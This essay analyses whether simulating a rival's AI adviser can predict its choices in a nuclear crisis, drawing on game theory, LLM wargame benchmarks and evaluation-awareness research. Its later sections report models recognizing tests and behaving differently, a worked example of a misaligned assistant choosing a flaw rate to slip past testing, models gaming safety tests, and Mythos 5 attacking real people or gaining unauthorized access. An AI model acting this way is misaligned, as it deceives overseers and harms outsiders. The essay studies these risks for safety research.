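Perfectly predicting what B's model will advise is not the same as predicting what B will do. On 27 October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, formally proposed air strikes and an invasion of Cuba. President Kennedy showed little interest. If Moscow had been able to simulate the Joint Chiefs perfectly, it would have expected an invasion that Kennedy never ordered.

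The effect on A's forecast is easy to work out. Say that when the copy pulls back, B's real model also recommends pulling back 99 per cent of the time. B's president follows the model's advice nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite. B then pulls back with probability

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892

That is already below the 90.9 per cent that A needs if its possible loss is ten times its possible gain. Presidents also probably overrule their advisers more often when the stakes are high, which is when A most needs the forecast to be right.

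The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi protects this human role, but only for the use of nuclear weapons. How much a broader rule would matter to A depends on what officials do under it. They could easily make the forecast wrong if they decide for themselves, but they hardly affect it if they approve whatever the model recommends.

Subordinates can also depart from what their leaders decide. On the night of 27 October, after the US Navy dropped practice depth charges, the submarine B-59 surfaced among American warships with its batteries exhausted. Planes flew over at 20 or 30 metres, shining searchlights and firing cannon. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said later that B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signaling officer was blocking the stairway, and Vasily Arkhipov,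 the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signaling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the man in charge of the torpedo.

This story isn't certain. Neither Ketov nor the crew members who confirm the order saw the exchange between the two men. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons, apart from suggesting that a captain in that position could have dived and believed himself at war. If the story is true, Moscow neither made nor knew about the most dangerous Soviet decision of the crisis. The report that the submarine commanders drafted for Moscow that December left the incident out. Even a perfect copy of Khrushchev's adviser, with every document on his desk, would have given Washington no warning of that decision.

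### What payoff tables are good for

Simple games can still help us understand crises. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, cites two political scientists who used them well. In 1971, Glenn Snyder reviewed how the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken apply to international politics. In 1978, Robert Jervis used several such games to analyse the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. His work helps explain how two governments that want only security can end up in an arms race.

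Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. In Clifton's version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and both get −10. In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. In a third, each driver goes straight 10 per cent of the time, so they crash in 1 per cent of games. If the payoff for a crash is −100 instead of −10, each goes straight only 1 per cent of the time, and they crash in one game out of 10,000.

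These few numbers help explain why leaders try to look as though they can't back down, why it is so dangerous when two leaders do this at once, and why war might be rarer when it would be more terrible. A could learn similar things from runs of B's model, such as whether it becomes more cautious as the expected damage from war rises. A could check that over hundreds of invented crises without getting every detail of any of them right.

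Chicken has three equilibria, and A can't tell from the table which one it is in. "They crash in 1 per cent of games" describes many crises, but A needs to know whether B will swerve in this one, and that may depend on a memo from B's generals or a cable sent that afternoon. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) describes this kind of analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision to a gambler's choice in a game of pure chance. Such an analogy can be good without being exact enough to justify risking a missile force on it.

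The right analogy is also much easier to find after a crisis. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War history, criticizes political scientists for building models of the Cuban crisis before there was rigorous evidence about it. Clifton, who is much friendlier to game theory, accepts that simple games leave out a lot of what happens between states, such as private information and long negotiations, and therefore recommends richer models of bargaining. Someone still has to specify what each side wants and knows in those models. Even to use a simple game, A must first decide which game the crisis is, and the same description of a danger can fit several.

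## How far the description changes what models choose

A mistake in A's briefing does no harm if B's model would have made the same choice without it. Researchers can measure how often that is the case by keeping a game fixed, rewriting the text around it and counting how many choices change.

### The same dilemma with and without a story

For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, turn AI risks from a public catalog into short first-person stories. Each of the 1,535 stories follows one of six simple games; 490 are Prisoner's Dilemmas and 379 are games of Chicken. In one story, a defense minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. The minister explains which outcomes would be better or worse without using numbers. Each of fifteen models then played both sides of every story.

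The sorting of risks into games also shows how hard it is for A to decide which game a crisis is. GPT-5.1 classed 604 of the catalog's 1,612 risks as strategic, meaning that several parties' choices affect each other, and matched each of these to an average of 3.01 of the six games. The researchers had told it to be inclusive, so a stricter rule would give a lower number. Still, one danger can fit several games. Two states racing to build autonomous weapons could be in a Prisoner's Dilemma or in a Stag Hunt, where each would rather hold back than race, as long as it can be sure that the other will hold back too.

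In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47 per cent of the time, averaged over the 15 models. The researchers then removed the stories and gave the models only the payoffs, with the moves labeled "Action A" and "Action B". Play at the Nash equilibrium, where both sides defect, now averaged 0.912, or about 91 games in 100. The table shows how often both sides cooperated for eight of the models. (Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, Meta makes Llama and xAI makes Grok.)

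| Model | With a story | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% |

With a story, the models range from 98 per cent to 2 per cent. Chance doesn't explain this spread, because when the researchers ran 13 of the models five times each on 278 of the scenarios, a model's overall score typically varied by only 1.6 points between runs.

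The models that defect haven't misunderstood the stories either. When Cobben and colleagues asked which game a story described, Gemini 3 Flash was right 97 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 96 per cent.

A model can cooperate in the story and defect in the table without being inconsistent. The weapons story involves people who could die if an autonomous drone misfires, while the table counts only the two ministers' payoffs. A model that gives any weight to those people's lives is therefore playing a different game in the story from the one in the table, where defecting scores more. The reason for the difference hardly matters to A, though. If A reduced its crisis to a payoff table, it would predict that Claude 4.5 Opus always keeps its missiles, but the same model nearly always cooperates when it is given the story.

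In a real crisis, B's model could easily receive a story with numbers in it, for instance if B's staff use a planning program that prints the expected losses for each option, but it is unlikely to receive a bare payoff table. Cobben and colleagues tested stories with payoffs added, using the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Adding the payoffs raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and cut the share of outcomes that were best for the two sides together by 10.6 points. Most of that drop came from the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models, whose shares fell by 15 to 30 points. The share hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

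How much the story matters also depends on the game. In Chicken, removing it changed the average by only two points, and nine of the 14 models that took both tests moved by five points or less. A crash is so costly in Chicken that the payoffs alone are probably enough to make most models swerve. (There were exceptions. Grok 4.1 Fast did far better without the story, and the small Llama 3.2 3B did far worse.)

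A single extra sentence can undo this caution. In another experiment with six models, researchers told each side in Chicken that the other had promised to swerve, or had signed a binding contract to do so. Crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent after a promise and 38 per cent after a contract. Going straight is the best reply to someone who is sure to swerve, but if both sides receive the same assurance and go straight, they crash. This is a problem for A, whose plan is to make a commitment that B believes. If B's real model reads A's pledge and the copy doesn't, the two may well choose differently.

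### Allies, enemies and bedtime stories

Two stories can differ in many ways, so it helps to control what goes into them. In an early attempt, Lorè and Heydari (2024) used five fixed settings and found that GPT-3.5 was very sensitive to the setting, while GPT-4 relied mainly on the structure of the game. Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, tested many more variations of a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They picked ten topics, made the two parties allies, enemies or neutral, and set each story in the real world or an imaginary one. A Llama model wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then chose twice in every story, with the two options in opposite order.

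GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 per cent of the time, with neutral parties 61 per cent and with enemies 44 per cent. The period also mattered, with Llama cooperating in 75 per cent of the stories about world politics in the twenty-first century, 48 per cent of those about the twentieth and 41 per cent of those about the fifth. A could therefore get one answer from testing B's model on a crisis set next year and another from testing it on the Cuban missile crisis, which A might choose because so many of the documents are public.

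Averages can hide large effects. GPT-4o cooperated 59 per cent of the time overall in both real and imaginary worlds, but in stories about allies in the fifth century, it cooperated 98 per cent of the time in the real world and 37 per cent in an imaginary one. A tester who looked only at the overall figures would have wrongly concluded that the choice of world doesn't matter.

Even relabelling "cooperate" as option B instead of option A changed 15 per cent of Llama's and Claude's choices and 21 per cent of GPT-4o's, though some of those changes may be ordinary randomness.

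Robinson and Burden could predict 70 to 74 per cent of a model's choices from the topic, the relationship, the type of world and the order of the options. Always guessing the more common answer would be right 59 per cent of the time for GPT-4o. But A needs 90.9 per cent accuracy if its possible loss is ten times its possible gain, so knowing roughly what kind of crisis B's model will face is not enough.

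Some of this variation may come from differences in the stakes the stories convey. The researchers told the Llama model that wrote the stories not to state the payoffs, so a story about lending terms at the World Bank conveys the difference between a payoff of 3 and one of 5 only loosely. This weakens the experiment as a test of framing, but A would have the same trouble describing the stakes of a real crisis.

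Text unrelated to the decision can also change what a model chooses. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) gave copies of Llama 3.1 70B a bedtime story and then had them contribute to a shared pool of tokens. Copies given a story about teamwork contributed more than copies given a nonsense story or an instruction to maximize their own reward. The experiment is a weak parallel to a stray document in a crisis file, because the prompt stated that the story influenced the model's behavior.

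In another experiment, by contrast, changing the description made little difference. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a similar game. Each player got 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into the pool. Players could also join a group whose members rewarded and punished each other. Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, while OpenAI's o1-mini, which works through a problem at length before it answers, gave 5.4. The researchers then tried a narrative version of the instructions and, separately, different settings for the game. Llama still sustained cooperation and o1-mini still drifted into defection, largely as before.

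Llama 3.3 70B is also one of the models whose choices varied so widely in Robinson and Burden's stories, so the explanation is probably something about the game. Players in the token game can see what everyone contributed in earlier rounds, and that record may affect their choices more than the wording does. The comparison also used broad types of behavior, so a model can still count as a cooperator even if its contributions shift by a few tokens. The result is still mildly encouraging for A, because in a real crisis there is also a record of what each side has done, and A knows a good part of it.

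### A deadline in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested models on a problem much closer to A's. He ran 21 crisis games, totalling 329 turns, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in an invented crisis. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own intended move and then chose its actual one. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne assigned these numbers up to 1,000 for scoring, but the models saw only written descriptions.

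Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20, and the models knew this. Payne recorded the highest level each model reached in each game. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 without a deadline (moving short-range nuclear weapons forward) and 900 with one (between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a last warning before destroying them). It used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it won none of four open-ended games and six of eight games with a deadline.

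Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at around 850 in both kinds of game. A tester who ran only open-ended crises would have thought GPT-5.2 was far safer than Claude Sonnet 4.

In one game against Gemini, each government believed that its rival meant to overthrow it, and the deadline was turn 20. For 18 turns GPT-5.2 was restrained by the standards of this tournament, and often did less than it had threatened. On turn 17 it moved nuclear weapons forward, as announced. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but launched a full-scale conventional attack instead. Gemini predicted another conventional move because GPT-5.2 had done less than it announced. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes on military targets, and one of the game's rules then turned these into an attack on Gemini's capital and cities.

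Gemini had seen how GPT-5.2 behaved for 18 turns of the same crisis. It based its prediction for turn 19 on turns when there was still time to recover, but by turn 19 there was almost none. Someone with a copy of GPT-5.2 could probably have predicted better by running it on the turn 19 briefing, which included the deadline. Running it on the turn 10 briefing would have risked the same mistake.

The stakes can also mislead a tester. At low levels of escalation, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Between levels 200 and 500, where the serious nuclear options begin, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. If A checked whether B's model does what it announces in minor border incidents, A would learn little about whether the model does so in a nuclear standoff.

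Payne did not vary deadlines separately from scenarios, so it is hard to say how much of GPT-5.2's change was due to the deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. The games with deadlines included one about the overthrow of the government, whose briefing said that "all options must be considered", and one about an imminent attack, whose briefing said that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model might well escalate after reading either briefing, even without a deadline.

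There is some evidence that the deadline itself matters. GPT-5.2 also used a nuclear weapon in a dispute over mining rights, on the last of 15 turns, because it saw certain defeat as the only alternative. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier runs of the imminent-attack scenario without an enforced deadline.

A deadline changes the rules of the game as well as its description. The side that held more territory when time ran out won, so a side that was behind on the last turn had little to lose by gambling. GPT-5.2 may simply have responded sensibly to that. A would need to know about the deadline either way.

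The sample is small too. GPT-5.2's two medians are based on six and eight results, with its game against itself counted twice. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, which is 1,000 on the scale. To imitate accidents, Payne had added a rule that gave any choice at the nuclear levels a 5 to 15 per cent chance of escalating by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, when this rule escalated its choices of 725 and 950. Only Gemini chose 1,000 deliberately, and it did so once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and these may not behave the same way.

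Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and none of the three models chose one in any game. This may not be a trait A can count on, because all of Payne's briefings warned, in one form or another, that backing down or losing would be disastrous. The games don't show whether the models would still avoid concessions without such a warning.

### The name of the country

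*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler questions, so the researchers could change one detail and keep the rest the same. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Seventy-six are about how far to escalate in a crisis, and the rest are about acquiring nuclear weapons, stopping others from acquiring them, and arms control. The scenarios leave the deciding country blank, so the researchers could put different countries into the same situation. In the escalation scenarios, they could also add sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

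This gave them 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each one five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The researchers shuffled these options every time.

The country's name made a big difference. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when North Korea was deciding, 20 per cent when it was Pakistan and 10 per cent when it was the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models evidently draw on what they learned about a country in training, even if it isn't in the briefing. If A calls the two countries Alpha and Beta to hide the purpose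 of its test, it therefore can't expect the same choices.

The alarming sentences had less effect. Those about national survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, another Chinese model. The researchers found no significant change for the other five models. Most models also gave similar answers whether the added text mentioned a strategic strike or a smaller, tactical one.

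GPT-5.2 took part in both nuclear studies. It used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's games with a deadline, but in the benchmark it, like every other model, recommended using them in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use nuclear weapons and a single question offers only one. Even so, the multiple-choice answers alone would have been a poor guide to how GPT-5.2 played those games.

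Multiple choice can also leave out the answer a model would prefer. Jensen and colleagues repeated a few prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models picked it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, though the original question had allowed only yes or no. A wants to know whether B's model pulls back or holds, but the model might prefer to pull back half the missiles and wait to see what A does.

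Language may matter as well. All the benchmark's prompts were in English, but Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. A state that translated its rival's documents before giving them to the copy would risk changing what the copy chooses.

In the 25 scenarios about whether to acquire nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time, and changing the country had no significant effect. But a model that is cooperative on one question may not be on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent of its answers. So A can't test B's model on arms control and assume the result holds for a standoff.

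### When the same prompt gets different answers

Models' answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. In the escalation scenarios, all five runs gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, 78 per cent of nuclear recommendations came from prompts on which it had also given a non-nuclear answer. A could easily miss this variation with one or two runs but would find it with a hundred.

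The models in Cobben and colleagues' study seem steadier. Across the five runs, a scenario's most common result came up 92 per cent of the time. The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because a model that gives one answer 92 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row only about 66 per cent of the time. The models in the benchmark also had up to five options instead of two.

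Suppose B's model is as steady as that, and A's simulated context is perfect. A's best guess is the most common choice, which will be right about 92 per cent of the time. That is just above the 90.9 per cent threshold, but well below the 99 per cent that A needs when its possible loss is a hundred times its possible gain. Any mistake in the context reduces the match rate. Both studies used a temperature of 1, which is fairly random, so B could make its model more predictable by lowering the temperature, or by having the model answer many times and following the majority.

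### What A has to match

A can't reproduce everything in B's briefing, so it should concentrate on the details that change choices. On present evidence these include:

- any deadline, and what happens when it passes
- the real names of the countries, and whether they are allies or enemies
- promises and agreements between the two sides
- numerical estimates of what each outcome is worth
- the options open to the model, and the language of the documents

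The order of the options matters less, and A can shuffle them as Jensen and colleagues did. If B's software always lists the options in the same order, A would do better to use that order.

The prompts in these studies were at most a few pages long, but the file in a real crisis could run to thousands. In a file that long, one sentence might have much less effect, or many more sentences might matter. A can investigate this with its copy, but it has to vary the details in combination, because of cases like GPT-4o's fifth-century allies. Ten details with two versions each make 1,024 briefings, and running each one 100 times takes 102,400 runs, about a quarter of the number in the nuclear benchmark.

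That would show A which facts it most needs to find out. If it can't, it has to use an average, which may be of little use. Suppose A thinks a deadline is as likely as not, and takes Payne's small sample at face value. It would put the chance of GPT-5.2 using nuclear weapons at about 58 per cent, halfway between 17 and 100. That forecast is about 41 points off whether or not there is a deadline.

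How careful A must be also depends on the model. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in 98 per cent of 490 different Prisoner's Dilemma stories and was the most consistent of the 13 models that Cobben and colleagues ran repeatedly. If B relied on this model and the crisis was presented to it as a similar story, A could get quite a few details wrong and still predict its choice. But GPT-5.1 wrote all 490 stories from one template, and each offers a single choice between two moves. Claude also stopped cooperating when the game was presented without a story.

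Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B come next. They cooperated in at least 75 per cent of the stories, and their choices hardly changed when the researchers added numbers. But Robinson and Burden's results show that GPT-4o and Llama can cooperate far less when the details of the story change. GPT-5.2's cooperation looks fragile in all the studies that included it, except on questions such as whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons.

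A can't predict a model's choices from its maker either. In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4, made by the same company as Claude 4.5 Opus, threatened the enemy's cities or went further in 64 per cent of its games, though those games were very different from a one-page dilemma.

Defection can be easier to predict. Grok 4.1 Fast almost never reached mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, whether or not the game was presented with a story, so A could have forecast its choice from a fairly crude briefing. Its provider has since withdrawn the model, so if B had relied on it, A would now have to test the replacement from scratch.

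## Whether the model can tell that the crisis is not real

If A leaves a deadline out of its briefing, the copy may be gentler or more aggressive than B's real model, so the mistake can hurt B as easily as help it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is more dangerous for A because it can push every simulation in the same direction, possibly the one B would choose.

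Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. The software made all the cars look cleaner than they were, whereas a gauge with random errors would have made some look cleaner and others dirtier. Kovařík and colleagues use this example in their 2025 paper on AI testing, and also describe a case in which nobody meant to cheat. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to avoid fast replicators, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. B's model might similarly learn in training to behave differently when tested, without B's government knowing.

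### How recognition pays in the missile game

A's promise to do whatever the copy does can still work if the copy makes some random mistakes. But if B's model pulls back in simulation and holds in reality, B earns 4 points (3 because A pulls back and 1 more for holding) instead of 3. Pulling back is then no longer B's best reply to the promise, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. If A expects this, it won't make the promise, and both states will hold their missiles.

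Recognition doesn't have to be perfect for this to happen. Let r be the chance that B's model concludes that a real crisis is real, and t the chance that it wrongly concludes the same about a simulated one. If the model holds whenever it thinks the crisis is real and otherwise pulls back, B averages

3(1 − t) + r

This is more than 3 whenever r is more than three times t. With r at 60 per cent and t at 10 per cent, B averages 3.3 points and A only 1.3. In a thousand runs, A would see the copy hold about 100 times, and could easily attribute that to ordinary variation between runs.

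### What a test is worth if the model is strategic

Kovařík and colleagues work out how much testing can show about an AI that reasons strategically. In their example, a company has built a coding assistant that may be misaligned, meaning here that it aims to slip security flaws into the code it writes. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no flaw. Customers then use it 10,000 times. The table shows the results for a misaligned assistant under three assumptions.

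| Assumption | Chance of passing all the tests | Flawed programs if released |
|---|---|---|
| It inserts flaws at a fixed rate of 1 per cent | 0.004% | 100 |
| It always knows whether it is in a test | 100% | 10,000 |
| It can never tell, and picks the rate that suits it best | 37% | 10 |

The fixed rate is the comforting case, but it assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the assistant recognizes every test and cares only about what happens after release, it writes clean code 1,000 times and flawed code from then on. A well-behaved assistant would produce exactly the same test results, so they give the company no information about real conduct. (They do still show the least that the assistant is capable of, which is why tests of ability, like the US government's tests of DeepSeek, suffer less from this problem.)

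In the third case the assistant has to choose a single probability p of inserting a flaw, which applies in tests and in real use alike. It gets one point for each flaw after release and nothing for clean code, so it wants to make

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

as large as possible. A higher p means more flaws after release but a smaller chance of getting there. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes all the tests about 37 per cent of the time and inserts about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses. So testing catches a misaligned assistant nearly two times out of three, and makes it behave almost perfectly if it does get through.

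Passing doesn't prove that the assistant is safe. If the company initially put the chance of misalignment at 50 per cent, it should still put it at about 27 per cent afterwards. But the company's problem is harder than A's, because it will use the assistant 10,000 times and A is worried about only one decision. An AI that chose p = 1/1,001 and passed would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying A in that decision.

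Conditions are even more favorable in the missile game, because B gains something from cooperating. If B's model can't tell the two settings apart and holds with probability p in both, B's average payoff is 3 − 2p, so its best choice is p = 0, even if A runs the copy only once. A can also see immediately whether the copy held, whereas a company might overlook a well-hidden security flaw.

How well a simulation predicts the real decision therefore depends on whether the model can tell that the crisis is not real. To prevent the model from telling, Kovařík and colleagues suggest either making the tests fully realistic or limiting the real inputs so that they match the tests.

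### Where the suspicion comes from

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two causes of evaluation awareness. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research body.) Environment-driven awareness comes from an unrealistic setting, such as tool outputs that look invented or a user who doesn't behave like one. Task-driven awareness comes from the nature of the task. B's model might detect the test from its environment if A imitated B's diplomatic cables badly. Even perfect imitations might not prevent task-driven awareness, because the model would still be answering questions about nuclear missiles.

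To reduce the first kind, the researchers built a scaffold that closely imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Another AI model played the user and made up the tool outputs. The researchers collected records of the Institute's staff using the real Claude Code, summarized the tasks, and re-created them in the scaffold. Finally, they showed models a real record next to a simulated one and asked which was the evaluation.

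The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, correctly distinguished the simulation from real use 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Most of the models did worse than chance. For routine coding, then, the two were nearly indistinguishable.

That success didn't carry over to high-stakes work. The same scaffold also presented scenarios in which a model could sabotage AI safety research. Every model in the comparison rated these as more test-like than the real records, often citing the high stakes. Some mentioned without being asked that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent of cases when it reasoned before answering and 26.5 per cent when it didn't. For the early Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1 and 12.7 per cent.

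A missile crisis is much more serious than the sabotage of a research project, and newer models are more likely to suspect a test. According to a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the Institute found in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs of one test.

Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months, Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. One of them was DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model that the US government ran in April. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 as another and attributes the finding to the lab Neo Research.

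A could try to keep only the runs in which the copy doesn't say it suspects a test, but a model can suspect one without writing it down. Models are also getting better at thinking without writing. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best in the Institute's tests was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the Institute's report on these tests, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

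### Suspicion that changes nothing

A model can recognize a test and still do what it would have done anyway. In that case the recognition is harmless to A.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. So what the copy thinks A is testing may matter more to A than whether the copy suspects a test. The copy might hold its position if it thought the crisis was a test of firmness, but pull back if it thought the crisis was a test of restraint.

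All six models also did worse in the tests than in real use, the reverse of what Volkswagen's cars did. If B's model were like this, the copy might hold when the real model would have pulled back. A would then hold too, and B would get 0 instead of 3. B would therefore have a strong incentive to help A build a better simulation.

That isn't true of every model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 per cent to 7 per cent, but the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 per cent to 53. The results come from a few days' work in one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative, but the difference between the two versions is large.

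Since A has the weights, it can also look for suspicion inside the copy. Anthropic does this with its own models. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test is connected to something the model chose to do. The judge found such a connection in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic reports little or nothing about which way the awareness pushed those choices, or how far. A would need to know both. A copy that becomes more cautious when it suspects a test leads A to underestimate the danger from the rival's AI, while one that becomes more reckless only makes A too careful.

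### Would a real crisis look like a test too?

A good reply to all of this is that a real crisis may make B's model as suspicious as a simulated one does. Souly and colleagues make the general point that if tests and real use involve the same tasks, task-driven suspicion should arise in both, and the tests still represent real behavior reasonably well. r and t would then be equal. Even a model that cared only about real outcomes could not exploit A's promise, because it could never tell when it was safe to hold.

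Models can mistake real things for simulated ones. In July 2026, during one of the Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the evaluation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies gave similar results. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts linked to cyber evaluations.

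These cases only partly support the reply. The models were in evaluations and were wrong only about how far the evaluation extended, whereas B's adviser in a real crisis would not be in an evaluation.

It is not very reassuring when a model calls a crisis fictional, because a model that mistook a real crisis for an exercise might be careless with real missiles. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model thought it was in a simulation. If the copy orders a strike, A shouldn't dismiss the result because the copy called the crisis fictional.

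The reply fails if the real context contains any further sign that it is real. Suppose B's model puts the chance of a test at 95 per cent, or odds of 19 to 1, whenever it reads about a missile crisis, simulated or not. It then receives evidence that is 100 times as likely to appear in a real crisis as in a simulated one. The odds become 19 to 100, and the chance of a test drops to 16 per cent. The copy never receives this evidence, so its estimate stays at 95 per cent.

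Kovařík and colleagues analyse a version of this in which some real inputs contain an unmistakable sign that they are real. If such signs are common enough, a misaligned AI does best to behave perfectly until it sees one. Testing then gives the company no information, however many tests it runs. In the missile game, if the chance of such a sign in the real crisis is Q, B averages 3 + Q and A averages 3(1 − Q). At Q = 10 per cent, A still gets 2.7, far better than the 1 it would get if both held. But if A's possible loss is a hundred times its possible gain, A can tolerate a Q of only about 1 per cent.

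A real crisis would probably provide many such signs. B's model would have access to secret files that A has never read, and events would unfold over days in ways that fit everything else the model could look up. B also controls much of its model's input, and if B wants to cheat, it has no reason to make the real crisis look simulated.

Signs that appear only in tests do less damage than signs that appear only in real use. If nothing in real use shows that it is real, an AI that notices nothing odd will conclude that it is probably not in a test, and may misbehave. Some of the tests will also contain nothing odd, so the tester can catch the misbehavior there. A can therefore tolerate an occasional slip in its simulated briefing. The greater risk is that the real file contains something A could never have written.

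### Making the simulation more believable

Several groups worked on more realistic simulations in 2026. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tested two methods in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). In critique refinement, the AI running the simulation drafts several versions of each message or tool output. A copy of the model under test criticizes the drafts and, after some revision, picks the one that looks most like real use. The other method, DISH, runs the model inside the software people use it with, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation.

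The researchers then showed the model under test a simulated transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one about half the time. The table shows how often it chose the simulated one before and after critique refinement.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
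| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

These are real gains, but all four models still usually spotted the simulation, partly because the simulated tasks were often more dramatic than the real ones. So the researchers also re-created 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages and compared each with the original. Even with the same task, neither method alone reached 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so these newer models could still detect the simulation from the environment.

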